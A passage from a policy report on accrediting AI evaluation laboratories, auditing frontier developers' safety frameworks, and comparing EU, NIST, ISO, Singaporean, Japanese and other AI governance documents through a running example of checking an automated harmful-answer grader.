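Evaluation results should therefore come from accredited laboratories. A product certifier can then compare a laboratory's figure with a pass mark, and an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor can check that the developer acted on it. ISO notes that ISO/IEC 42006 can be used in wider schemes under ISO/IEC 17065.

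To use ISO/IEC 17025 for this, the field would need several things that it mostly lacks:

- *Written methods with a narrow scope.* Accreditation covers named tests. "The share of harmful answers to a fixed set of single-message requests, graded by a model and checked by people" could qualify. "AI safety testing" could not.
- *Reference material.* A chemist checks an instrument against a sample of known content. A laboratory that uses automated graders would need a set of answers on whose marks a panel of specialists had already agreed. Someone outside the industry would have to keep the set secret so that developers couldn't train on it.
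- *Comparisons between laboratories.* Suppose two laboratories test the same build with the same 1,000 requests, and one finds 30 harmful answers while the other finds 60. The Wilson intervals, 2.1 to 4.3 per cent and 4.7 to 7.6 per cent, don't overlap, and the choice of requests can't explain the gap. Most likely the laboratories disagree about what counts as harmful, which neither would discover alone.
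- *A fixed item to test.* The developer has to keep the exact build available for repeat tests, including any filters around it.
- *Assessors who know the subject.* UKAS or ANAB would need people who can judge a test of hacking skills as well as a filing system.

A developer's own evaluation team could also apply for accreditation, because ISO/IEC 17025 covers in-house laboratories. A customer should therefore treat accreditation as evidence of competence, and ask separately who paid for the test and who could have stopped the results from being published.

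### Reviewing a frontier developer from inside and outside

The ISO audit assesses the company's management system as a whole. For the largest developers, it is more urgent to check whether they keep the promises in their safety frameworks. California's SB 53 now makes some of those promises enforceable.

An internal audit team is the obvious place to start. It already has access, it can look at every release instead of two a year, and it creates no new risk of leaks. It works best if it reports to the board and never audits its members' own work. Outsiders may still doubt a favourable report from the company's own employees.

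*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) examines reviews in which an independent party assesses whether a company follows its own safety framework. Anthropic and G42, a technology group from Abu Dhabi, had already committed to such reviews. Homewood and colleagues expect three benefits: better compliance, since people tend to perform better when they expect an audit; assurance for outsiders, including rival developers; and assurance for the company's own board, which may overestimate how much it knows. Staff sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they never raised with senior management.

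A reviewer can translate the safety framework into controls and check each one. The reviewer can also use the framework as it stands, which takes less work but leaves them on their own to interpret phrases such as "appropriate validation". A third method is to rate the maturity of each process, which is better suited to tracking gradual improvement than to deciding whether a promise was broken.

How much the reviewer learns depends mainly on access. Homewood and colleagues distinguish four kinds of information, which would look like this for the grader check:

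| Information | What it covers | What the reviewer would see | What could still go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | How the company means to govern itself | The published framework and a chart naming the head of evaluations | The check never happened. |
| Procedural | How it puts its policies into practice | The written control and internal reports on past checks | Someone wrote the reports without doing the work. |
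| Operational | Whether people follow the procedures | Interviews with the two specialists | The specialists misremember, or prefer not to say. |
| Technical | The models and the systems around them | The grader, its logs and the individual marks | The harmful answers in the test are unusually easy to catch. |

The "minimalist" option is a review by one of the Big Four accounting firms that uses only structural information, takes place when the company chooses, and ends with a public acknowledgement that it happened. This would show very little, because a reviewer who has read a published policy and an organisation chart knows roughly as much as a careful journalist. The acknowledgement could also mislead customers into assuming that someone looked at the records. The "comprehensive" option adds subject experts, all four kinds of information, a full set of controls, a public summary, and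 a yearly schedule. It would also have the company delay certain actions until it complies in key areas. Combining accountants with subject experts makes sense because an accounting firm knows how to sample records and resist pressure from a client, and an evaluation firm such as METR or Apollo Research can recognise a bad test.

Giving reviewers access creates a security risk because they may see security systems and unreleased plans. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020, though that count isn't limited to auditors and so doesn't measure the risk of a review. Developers can borrow precautions from other sensitive industries, such as a supervised reading room, separate permissions for each reviewer and a log of every file opened. Small companies may struggle with the fees and staff time a review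 requires.

Even the comprehensive version assesses only whether a company follows its framework. Homewood and colleagues call this *compliance* and distinguish it from *adequacy*, which is whether the framework is good enough for the risk. A company that promises only to validate its graders "periodically" can pass a compliance review every year. Someone also has to judge adequacy, and that person should not be an accountant.

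### Who chooses and pays the auditor

ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids certifiers from consulting on the management systems they certify, but the client still selects and pays the certifier. A reviewer of a frontier developer is in a weaker position, because there are only a handful of clients and losing one would damage the reviewer's business.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards, oversee them, and assign them to audits, so that developers could no longer shop for a lenient one. Companies that opted in would pay fees to fund the system, some of which would help new firms enter the market.

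Garcia and Siegel Singh complain that AI safety claims rest entirely on tests by developers or by vendors whom developers select. That overlooks the government institutes, though these also need a developer's consent. Garcia and Siegel Singh cite the auditing of company accounts as one model, but the clearinghouse would go further than the American system, in which the PCAOB registers and inspects auditors but listed companies still choose their own.

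Opting in is the weak point, because a developer that expects a bad result has the most reason to stay out unless a law or a large buyer requires it to take part. Political pressure is another concern. Garcia and Siegel Singh want private auditors to do the testing because, they argue, recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. But a federal body that assigns auditors to developers would face the same pressure, and Congress would have to protect it.

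The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could miss the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies better than it protects the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace a human decision, and employers largely decide for themselves whether their tools qualify. The same could easily happen with graders. If a rule required audits only of evaluations that "determine" a release, developers would say that theirs only inform it.

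### Britain's roadmap, one year on

Britain has tried to improve AI auditors before deciding what they should certify. In September 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology counted 524 companies in the AI assurance market, which it valued at about £1 billion a year. The department's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) found that the quality of their services was unclear. Certificates of competence in AI assurance existed, but none came from an organisation accredited by the United Kingdom Accreditation Service.

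DSIT considered professional certification or registration for individuals, certification of assurance processes such as bias audits, and accreditation of whole firms. It chose to start with individuals because it judged the market too immature for the other two. It left certification of AI products out of the roadmap. It promised a consortium to develop the profession, a skills framework, work to identify the information that assurance firms need, and an £11 million innovation fund with a first round in spring 2026.

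Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026) reports that the consortium started in June 2026. BCS, the professional body for computing, leads it for an initial term of one year. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* lists UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute among the founding members. The consortium's tasks include developing a voluntary code of ethics.

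The code, the skills framework and the map of information needs were still in progress in September, according to *One year on* (2026), an event page from the industry association techUK. The fund's status is less clear. The OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) listed it as active in July, but in September techUK was still asking what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications".

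The most useful product so far may be the new Centre for AI Measurement at NPL, Britain's national authority on measurement. Crick (2026), in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*, describes the centre as part of the fund and reports that it asked for evidence, until 9 October, on which testing problems to tackle first. NPL routinely works on uncertainty and traceability, the chain of comparisons that links a result to a shared reference. Laboratory accreditation depends on both.

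### Accrediting evaluators now, or waiting

DSIT has serious reasons for waiting. Accreditors have few standards to apply, and the services on offer differ so much that general requirements are hard to write. Certifying a method too early may suggest that experts agree on it when they don't, and then make it harder to change. Certification is also slow, and a frontier developer may have replaced its model before approval is granted. DSIT cites a 2021 survey on Common Criteria, a scheme for certifying the security of IT products, in which approval took an average of six months to a year and many firms stayed away because of the cost.

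That last objection is stronger against certifying each model than against accrediting laboratories, because a laboratory goes through accreditation once and can then test many models. It does have to extend its scope of accreditation when it adopts a new method.

One reason to start now is that people already rely on these results. Customers who buy evaluations can't easily tell whether the firm doing them is careful. The EU's Code of Practice excuses a developer from using external evaluators if it can't find qualified ones, and without a public list, who counts as qualified depends largely on whether the regulator accepts the developer's claim. The 19-month gap between ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 42006 is another reason not to delay.

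Much of ISO/IEC 17025 doesn't depend on a mature science of AI. A laboratory can keep complete records, report its uncertainty, disclose who pays it and withhold a result when its grader fails a check, whatever experts later decide about the best benchmark. The sceptics are right about construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. Nobody yet has a dependable way to validate a test of whether a model would help a group build a biological weapon, because there are hardly any examples of the outcome the test should predict. An accredited laboratory could measure the wrong thing very precisely, and its accreditation would make the result seem more trustworthy than it was.

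It therefore seems sensible to accredit a few narrow methods now, such as refusal tests with a human check of the grader, and to leave judgements about catastrophic risk to expert reviewers and the institutes. Public buyers could create demand for accredited testing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want UKAS to certify (in standards terms, accredit) firms that meet their proposed requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure, which would give departments a list of suppliers. If researchers found that a method didn't work, UKAS could remove it from a firm's accreditation without closing the firm.

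## Comparing the results across jurisdictions and standards bodies

A laboratory accredited in Britain may test a model sold in Lyon, Singapore and Dallas, where customers and regulators work from different documents. The developer would like to show all of them the same evidence, but whether it can depends on what each document requires. Titles are not a reliable guide to those requirements. For example, Korea's "Framework Act" on AI is a statute, while NIST's "framework" is voluntary.

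### Five questions for any document

The same questions work for a law, a standard or a guide:

1. What is its legal status?
2. Does it govern a system, a process or an organisation?
3. How does it define risk?
4. What counts as evidence?
5. Who checks?

Vinod Dhiman, a programme manager in Virginia, used the first four to compare three documents in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, which came out in August 2026. This table condenses the comparison and adds the fifth:

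| | EU AI Act, high-risk rules | NIST AI RMF | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Binding law | Voluntary guidance | Voluntary standard with certificates |
| What it governs | An AI system, and the firms that supply or use it | The process of managing risk over a system's life | The organisation's management system |
| How it defines risk | By a list of uses, drawn up in advance | By measurement in context, repeated over time | By the organisation's own assessment, including the impact on people |
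| Evidence | Technical documentation and a conformity assessment | The organisation's own records | Certificate, Statement of Applicability, audit trail |
| Who checks | Often the provider itself, then national authorities | Nobody, unless a customer or agency asks | A certification body |

Dhiman argues that the differences in the first three rows "cannot be mapped away", because they would remain however closely the wording matched. Many crosswalks, however, imply that a firm that has met one set of requirements has more or less met the others.

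Because standards and statutes differ in legal status, a certificate can't substitute for compliance with a statute. A bank with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has shown that its management system conforms to the standard, but a regulator could still fine it if one credit-scoring system violated the law.

The second difference affects how firms keep records. The bank may have a sound policy on checking training data that satisfies an ISO auditor, but Article 10 of the AI Act concerns the data behind a particular system, so the bank also needs a record for that system. A firm may have to file the same work as an organisational control, a record for the system and a NIST outcome, and a single link between two lists can't show all three.

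Dhiman somewhat overstates the third difference. The Act starts from a list, but Article 6(3) lets a provider argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. But this exemption never applies to systems that profile people, so credit scoring remains high-risk regardless of the bank's test results.

#### Keeping three verdicts

Because the three documents define risk differently, they can give different answers about the same system. Dhiman's rule is to record all three answers and never average them or let one replace another. Credit scoring is one of the worked cases, and invented results show why the rule matters:

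- Under the AI Act, the system is *high-risk*, because Annex III lists assessments of people's creditworthiness.
- Under NIST's framework, the remaining risk is *low*. The bank has measured the system's error rates for men and women and found a gap of half a percentage point.
- Under ISO/IEC 42001, the bank's own assessment is *medium*, since a fault could affect 40,000 applicants before anyone noticed.

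The average would be "medium". If the bank's software then assigned controls by that label, the system could lose the logging and human oversight that the law will require from December 2027. Conversely, a chatbot that advises people in debt may do badly in tests without appearing on any legal list, and its absence shouldn't cancel the bad result.

The method has four remaining steps. The bank first lists its AI systems and records the legal class of each. It then builds one set of controls for each class. Next, it designs evidence that can serve all three documents. In this case, the evidence is model documentation, bias and performance evaluations, decision logs and an assessment of the effect on fundamental rights. Finally, it monitors the system and updates the controls.

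Dhiman acknowledges that nobody has tested the taxonomy in the field, and proposes trying it on real systems and counting how many duplicated controls it removes compared with running three separate programmes. Until someone does this, the promised reduction in duplicated controls is a guess, although the rule about verdicts is well supported by argument.

### Singapore, Japan, Korea, Canada and Australia

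The guidance from these countries is voluntary, so legal status does little to tell it apart. The other four questions separate it better:

| | What it governs | How it treats risk | Evidence | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's Starter Kit | An application built on a language model, before release | Five named risks, with thresholds that each organisation sets | Test results for the application and its parts | The organisation, or a tester it hires |
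| Japan's guides | An AI system, including agents | Ten perspectives, and two more for agents | Evaluation results and red-teaming documents | The developer or provider |
| Canada's advice on reports | The report of an evaluation | More disclosure where a system could do more harm | The report itself | Its readers |
| The network's guide, which Australia promotes | An automated test of a model | Left to the user | Settings, code and logs | The evaluator |

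#### Singapore

Singapore's designated institute is a research body, the Digital Trust Centre, but most of the practical guidance comes from a government agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). In 2022 IMDA launched AI Verify, which combines questions about a company's processes with software tests under 11 principles, such as safety and fairness. AI Verify measures performance but doesn't set a pass mark, according to *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI Verify Testing Framework*, by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank.

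IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) is closer to a test manual. It covers false or invented answers, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leaks, and prompts designed to override an application's safeguards. The tester first examines only the application's outputs, then tests parts such as filters and document search. The second step can uncover faults that the first misses, because an application sometimes gives the right answer after retrieving the wrong documents.

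IMDA rejects a universal pass mark because a tool for medical diagnosis needs to be more accurate than one for general enquiries. Unlike most other public bodies, it suggests test sizes of at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. Tests of this size are good for finding faults but provide weak evidence that faults are rare. If an application gives no harmful answers to 50 prompts, the 95 per cent Wilson interval for its rate of harmful answers still extends to 7 per cent.

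A footnote in the kit gives the wrong number of prompts for detecting a failure rate of 0.01 per cent with 99.99 per cent confidence. It gives roughly 10,000, but the correct number is about 92,000. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing at least one such failure is about 63 per cent. If a control used the footnote's figure, a test that found no failures would provide much less assurance than the stated 99.99 per cent.

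IMDA considers it crucial that human experts test a smaller sample to make sure that an automated grader works as intended, especially when the stakes are high. This advice came partly from a pilot with companies, after which AI Verify Foundation (2025) reported that model graders were necessary at scale but needed careful design and human calibration. The pilot's participants also asked for testing standards and an accreditation framework.

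Singapore also provides tools. Moonshot, its open-source testing software, pairs one safety benchmark with a grader chosen because it misses fewer unacceptable answers than the alternatives. Missing few unacceptable answers is the right criterion for the developer in the running example, but a grader's results on a public benchmark don't show how well it grades the developer's own answers. GovTech Singapore's *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026) offers software for checking this by comparing model graders with human annotations. Anyone using the tools should check which version of the guidance the tools follow, because AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* describes four risks and omits biased decisions, the fifth in the January kit.

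#### Japan

Japan AISI's *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* (2024) starts from the condition a system should be in rather than from a test. It covers ten perspectives, including fairness, robustness and data quality, and gives example items for each. For toxic output, the desired state is a system that keeps harmful answers, such as those on terrorism or crime, under control. This would make a good objective for a control, but it doesn't specify who should act, what they should do or what record they should keep, so the firm has to write nearly everything else.

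Japan AISI's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) is easier to turn into controls. It divides the work into three processes and gives examples of the documents that each should produce. A firm could use these examples as the first draft of its evidence list.

Both guides are for developers and providers to use themselves. The evaluation guide builds on Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, which the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications presents as a basis for voluntary measures. Japan's AI law, in full effect since September 2025, promotes AI and has no penalties for developers that skip an evaluation. Japan AISI (2026) describes a task force of companies, with no lead company, that is working on a shared environment for running safety evaluations.

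#### Korea, Canada and Australia

Korea also has a general AI statute, in effect since January 2026. Unlike Japan's, it carries fines. The Korean guidance that foreign firms are most likely to find in a crosswalk is a guidebook on developing trustworthy AI from the Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA), a standards organisation. Following the guidebook doesn't necessarily meet the statute's requirements, so a firm in Korea should record the two separately.

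Canada's institute has concentrated on what evaluators should disclose. This makes its advice unusually easy to use elsewhere, since a report that follows it is useful under any of the other documents. No general AI statute backs this advice. The government's proposed AI and Data Act lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025.

Australia has taken the easiest route by promoting the network's joint guide instead of writing a national version. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources recommends the guide to organisations that assess models for governments and businesses, and links to the text on the British institute's website. Firms therefore have one fewer document to map, but the joint guide has gaps, including a lack of advice on interpreting results.

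### What the official crosswalks match

Governments have tried to connect some of these documents themselves, first in a 2023 table that links AI Verify to NIST's framework. According to *Singapore and the US to Deepen Cooperation In AI*, by Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), neither Singapore nor the US had completed such an exercise with another government before. IMDA announced that the two frameworks "are aligned".

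The table in NIST (2023) supports a more modest claim because it links the AI RMF's 19 categories rather than its 72 subcategories, and many of the links are very broad. For example, Measure 2, on evaluating systems for trustworthy characteristics, is linked to items under all 11 of AI Verify's principles, so a firm that followed every link would read most of the framework.

The table also leaves out AI Verify's technical tests, the part of AI Verify closest to an evaluation. FPF explains that NIST's framework has no testing software to match them with, so the tests have no official counterpart. They can still help a firm achieve a NIST outcome, for instance by measuring fairness across groups.

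IMDA's *Crosswalk Between NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) is much finer. It takes the 212 actions that NIST suggests for generative AI and links each to at least one AI Verify item, though with no stated relation or reason. The three subcategories closest to the grader statements fare differently:

| NIST subcategory | Its role in the grader check | AI Verify items in the crosswalk |
|---|---|---|
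| Map 2.3 | Drawing a representative sample | Safety 4.10.1 and 4.10.2, Data Governance 8.1.1 |
| Measure 1.3 | Having qualified people mark it | Accountability 9.10.1 |
| Measure 2.13 | Comparing their marks with the grader's | Safety 4.10.1 |

Like other links of this kind, these links show only where to start reading. Nineteen of the 212 actions link to a single item, Accountability 9.10.1.

Nothing in the 2025 crosswalk maps to the reproducibility principle in Singapore's AI Verify, although 11 of the 19 categories in the 2023 crosswalk did. The European Code requires reproducible results, so a firm that used the 2025 crosswalk to prepare for Europe would miss the AI Verify items most relevant to that requirement.

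The two tables can't safely be joined either. The 2023 table maps NIST's categories on third parties to Accountability 9.5. The 2025 table maps eight of the actions on third parties to 9.7.1 and none to 9.5, and it lists items under 9.5 beside actions on incidents. IMDA has evidently renumbered its framework, so software that matched the tables by item number would connect a rule about third parties to one about incidents.

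Japan and the United States took a different approach and compared definitions. NIST's *Crosswalk 1* sets those in the AI RMF beside those in Japan's AI Guidelines for Business. NIST uses ISO's definition of validation, which is confirmation through objective evidence that something meets the requirements for its intended use. The Japanese guidelines don't define validation. They define accuracy as the AI "works satisfactorily for the requirements", while NIST defines it as closeness to the true value. Grader A, which agrees with specialists on 90 per cent of answers but misses 40 per cent of the harmful ones, could be "satisfactory" if the requirement were 90 per cent agreement, but it would do worse if measured by its closeness to the true share of harmful answers.

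NIST's *Crosswalk 2* compares 39 topics and records differences on six, including red teaming, where only the American framework emphasises adversarial testing. The other 33 are marked "No differences noted". They include testing, although that row covers 21 NIST subcategories, and validity, despite the missing definition. According to a footnote, the phrase means only that nobody identified a major conceptual difference. Readers who skip the footnote will probably take the phrase as a finding of equivalence.

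NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* similarly warns that listing any crosswalk implies neither endorsement nor full coverage. The list includes TTA's December 2024 crosswalk for Korea. It also names Microsoft as the provider of the ISO/IEC 42001 crosswalk, so the 281 links that Tesseract Academy counted are a company's submission and deserve the same scrutiny as links from any other private source.

### ISO's committee and Europe's

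National guidance can become an international standard through ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, which produced ISO/IEC 42001. Europe has its own committee, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, which writes standards to support the AI Act. Their outputs can look alike but have different legal effects:

| | SC 42 | JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | National standards bodies from around the world | European national standards bodies, including Britain's BSI |
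| Work on testing | ISO/IEC 42119, a series on testing AI; a 2025 part gives an overview | Standards for the Act's high-risk requirements, such as accuracy and risk management |
| Effect in law | None, until a law or contract refers to a standard | A presumption of conformity, if the European Commission cites the standard |
| Access to the text | Usually for sale | Usually for sale |

#### When a European standard helps with the law

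A *harmonised* standard is one that the Commission has asked a European standards body to write in support of a law. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, a company that follows such a standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. An authority that disagrees has to show why. The presumption starts only when the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

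ISO/IEC 42001 is also a European standard, but that doesn't make it a harmonised standard under the AI Act. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise a certificate to "the European AI standard" without having any presumption of conformity.

The harmonised standards were not yet available when Dhiman made the comparison in August. JTC 21 had released its first major draft, on quality management, for public comment in October 2025. A company can use a standard to plan, but can't rely on it for the presumption of conformity until the text is final and cited in the Official Journal. Providers of general-purpose models can use the Code of Practice to show compliance until a harmonised standard exists.

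#### Speed, votes and prices

A new ISO standard commonly takes about three years because many countries have to agree on it. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) reports that ISO then reviews its standards every five years, while IEC's review periods range from three to 12 years. Japan AISI took 22 months to go from the first edition of its evaluation guide to version 1.20, which extended the guide to agents (Japan AISI, 2026). A rule that humans must check graders could remain valid through a five-year review cycle, but a list of suitable benchmarks would go out of date.

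Institutes have no vote in SC 42 or JTC 21. They have to work through their national standards body, send experts to its delegation, or publish something delegates want to copy. The United States can influence SC 42 through ANSI, which runs the committee's secretariat, but has no vote in JTC 21. Britain can influence both committees through BSI, even though it has left the EU.

In a 2024 article for the Atlantic Council, Courtney Lang argued that institutes should take their testing work to SC 42 early, because international standards would spread their methods and the committee's experience would improve their guidance. Working separately would duplicate effort, and Araujo and colleagues report that critics already saw the institutes as potentially redundant alongside standards bodies. Several institutes and agencies now aim to take this route. Japan AISI lists standards and certification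 among its priorities for the 2025 financial year, and IMDA calls its Starter Kit a first step towards codifying testing standards.

In December 2025, the standards bodies ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union made broader promises in a joint statement at a summit in Seoul. ANSI's *International Standards Organizations Issue Seoul Statement on AI Standards* (2025) lists four commitments, which concern social as well as technical factors, human rights, wider participation, and training. None sets a method or deadline for testing advanced models.

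The price of standards also limits who can check a claim. A small evaluator can read the Starter Kit for free but has to buy ISO/IEC 42001 before it can verify any link in a crosswalk. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in access to four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety, because such standards form part of EU law. That reasoning should help people who request access to harmonised AI standards, but it doesn't make ordinary ISO standards free.

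### Developers' frameworks and the risk standards

Frontier developers' own safety frameworks now also matter legally because of SB 53 and the European Code. Ziosi and colleagues compared five of these frameworks, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, with international standards on risk and safety. The main standards were ISO 31000, a general guide to managing risk, and ISO/IEC 23894, which adapts it to AI. The researchers left out ISO/IEC 42001 because it covers the whole management system.

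The clearest difference is in the thresholds. Aviation limits catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours. AI developers mostly define their thresholds in words, describing a capability or scenario that should trigger stronger safeguards. They rarely explain why they chose a threshold, or how likely and how severe the harm would be above and below it.

The running example has the same gap, because a harmful-answer rate of 3 per cent is a test result, not an amount of risk. If people send 10,000 dangerous requests a month, the model gives about 300 harmful answers. If one in 100 of those answers leads to a break-in that would not otherwise have happened, the result is about three extra break-ins a month. The number of requests and the break-in rate are both invented, and a real developer would struggle to estimate the break-in rate. But without such an estimate, nobody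 can explain why the limit should be 5 per cent instead of 1 or 10.

Risk standards also require a wide search for hazards, while the developers' frameworks tend to start from a fixed list of hazards, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Standards call for organisations to justify each safeguard and judge the risk that remains after it. Some developers cover these points. For example, Microsoft compares the risk before and after safeguards, and OpenAI explains how it selects safeguards and decides whether they are sufficient.

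In other respects, the developers' frameworks are ahead of the general standards. They include early warning signs that trigger deeper tests, channels for reporting incidents, and evaluations that give a model extra tools to bring out its abilities. Ziosi and colleagues found few of these in the general standards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), from the same research group, explains that most AI-specific risk standards were written for narrow systems, before today's general-purpose models.

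The two sets of documents are harder to map to each other because they use the word "evaluation" differently. In the risk standards, "risk evaluation" means comparing an estimated risk with the organisation's criteria. In AI, an "evaluation" is usually the test that comes before that comparison. If a drafter links the two because the words match, an auditor may accept test results as proof that somebody decided whether those results were good enough.

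Ziosi and colleagues worked from published documents, so the companies may have better reasons on file than they disclose. Companies also revise their frameworks often, and the comparison used versions from 2025. An auditor can still use the gaps it found as a list of questions, starting with where each threshold came from.

### The grader check in four places

The developer's strong control has two specialists mark 200 random answers, and it tests the grader on 100 answers that specialists have confirmed as harmful. Suppose the grader catches 91 of the 100 and stays within the limit on false alarms, so it passes. Here is how that check fits four of the documents:

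| | EU Code of Practice | NIST AI RMF | ISO/IEC 42001 | Singapore's Starter Kit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Voluntary, with the AI Act behind it | Voluntary | Voluntary, with certificates | Voluntary |
| What it governs | Models with systemic risk, and their developers' safety processes | The risk-management process | The organisation | The application |
| How it defines risk | Systemic risks, with measurable tiers | In context, against the firm's own tolerance | The firm's own assessment | Five risks, with the firm's own thresholds |
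| Human check of the grader | Not named, but a good way to show internal validity | One way to achieve Measure 2.13 | Required if the firm adopts it as a control | Advised, with no sample size |
| Useful evidence | The marks, the method and the evaluation results | The firm's records of the comparison | Proof that the control ran as written | A comparison based on the application's answers |
| Who checks | The EU's AI Office | Nobody by default | A certification body | The firm, or a tester it hires |

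The records would be useful under all four, but for different reasons. An ISO auditor would mainly use the dates and sign-offs to check whether the team followed its control. The AI Office would care more about whether the catch rate supports the reported share of harmful answers, and would also want evidence of external validity and reproducibility. A customer in Texas that uses NIST's framework could accept the file as it stands, because the framework leaves the choice of method to the firm.

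Singapore's kit raises a problem with using answers from the bare model to check the grader. If the specialists marked those answers, their marks don't show how the grader performs on an application with filters. The filters may remove the most blatant answers and leave the subtle ones, which the grader is more likely to miss. The developer would need a new sample of answers from the application.

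Language can also make a second check necessary. Members of the institutes' network tested two models in ten languages and found that safety behaviour can vary between languages. A grader that humans have checked only in English may misread answers in Malay or Mandarin. This applies as much in Lyon as in Singapore, whichever document the customer uses.

Evidence from a looser regime is harder to reuse. Suppose an application developer in Singapore asks one expert to review 20 of the grader's marks, and the expert agrees with all of them. That fits the wording of the Starter Kit, which sets no sample size. But if 4 per cent of answers are harmful, there is a 44 per cent chance that none of the 20 answers reviewed is harmful. The AI Office and a careful hospital would both have good reason to reject this review as evidence that the grader catches harmful answers.

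An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or a statement that the developer is "aligned with NIST" would be even less useful for this purpose without supporting records.

The developer should therefore keep the individual marks and either send them with the verdict or let the other party inspect them. The 91 catches give a 95 per cent Wilson interval of about 84 to 95 per cent, which meets the developer's objective of missing no more than one harmful answer in five. A hospital in Lyon might allow only one in ten. It could apply that limit to the same marks and see, without anyone repeating the work, that the check doesn't show that the limit is met.

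## Judging what the translation gains and loses

A hospital in Lyon can apply its own limit to a developer's evaluation scores only because someone turned a sentence of advice into a control that produces a record. It is harder to show that this work makes AI systems safer. Some of it does harm, because a control can omit the most important part of the guidance.

### How well the gains stand up

A control names someone who has to act, which developers' own policies often don't. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated twelve companies for SaferAI, a group that assesses how AI developers manage risk. Only Microsoft clearly designated risk owners, and seven of the twelve scored 10 per cent or less on this point. But there seems to be no study of whether naming an owner leads to better decisions about AI models.

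Repeatable checks let a second person find the first one's mistakes. They work well for logs and arithmetic but less well for automated graders, because a vendor can withdraw the model that does the grading. In its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance, an American civil rights group, called this risk a significant problem in its own tests of language models. A developer that keeps the scores human graders gave can at least check a replacement grader against them on the same answers.

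The best evidence on comparing suppliers comes from cybersecurity. Cyber Essentials is a British government scheme that turned general security advice into five areas of technical controls, with a certificate that lasts a year. DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024) surveyed 606 organisations that held or had once held a certificate. Of these, 61 per cent were more likely to choose a certified supplier, and 48 per cent spent less time on security checks when a supplier was certified. Buyers also had leverage, since the most common main reason for first getting certified, given by 35 per cent, was that government contracts required it.

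These answers show that buyers use the certificate, but not that they end up with safer suppliers. Only 8 per cent had noticed fewer incidents since they began using the scheme to manage supplier risks, and 57 per cent found it too difficult to judge.

Records also outlast the people who wrote them. In February 2025 xAI committed to letting outside teams test its safeguards, but by August its framework no longer included that commitment. Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function". Stelling and colleagues found both changes because the older versions were still available. Neither company clearly justified its change, so outsiders can't tell whether the changes reflect lessons learned or weaker commitments.

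### Whether certified organisations have safer AI

Nobody knows yet whether the process certified under ISO/IEC 42001 leads to safer AI systems. A certificate covers the process and not a system's safety, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also points out. Evidence on the standard's adoption "remains thin" because accredited certification is so recent, according to *LAAF* (2026), a paper on accountability for language-model applications.

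Workplace safety offers the most encouraging comparison. OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing health and safety at work, required processes rather than results, as ISO/IEC 42001 does. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with American injury statistics. They matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how injuries changed in each group. Certification reduced cases of injury and illness by an estimated 20 per cent. Workplaces that sought certification also had fewer injuries to begin with, so a buyer who attributed the whole difference to certification would have overestimated its effect.

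The result may not hold for every factory, since smaller studies of OHSAS 18001 elsewhere have found no clear improvement. It also may not carry over to AI, which has no statistics comparable to those on workplace injuries. Injuries are common and easy to count, and employers have long had to report them.

Self-selection is a bigger problem in the figures for Cyber Essentials. DSIT cites a finding that certified organisations made 80 per cent fewer insurance claims than others with the same policy, and the government's overview page, *Cyber Essentials scheme*, now gives 92 per cent. But The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that fewer than 1 per cent of eligible organisations held a certificate in early 2024, and those were probably more careful than most. The scheme's users rated their worry about an attack at 5.8 out of 10 on average, compared with 3.7 for organisations that had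 never joined.

A smaller figure in DSIT's evaluation may be more relevant to AI because it concerns ISO/IEC 27001, the security counterpart of ISO/IEC 42001. The evaluation surveyed 53 organisations that were certified to ISO/IEC 27001 but not to Cyber Essentials, and 42 per cent of them said they met only some of the Cyber Essentials technical controls. An organisation can evidently have a certified management system and still lack basic technical controls.

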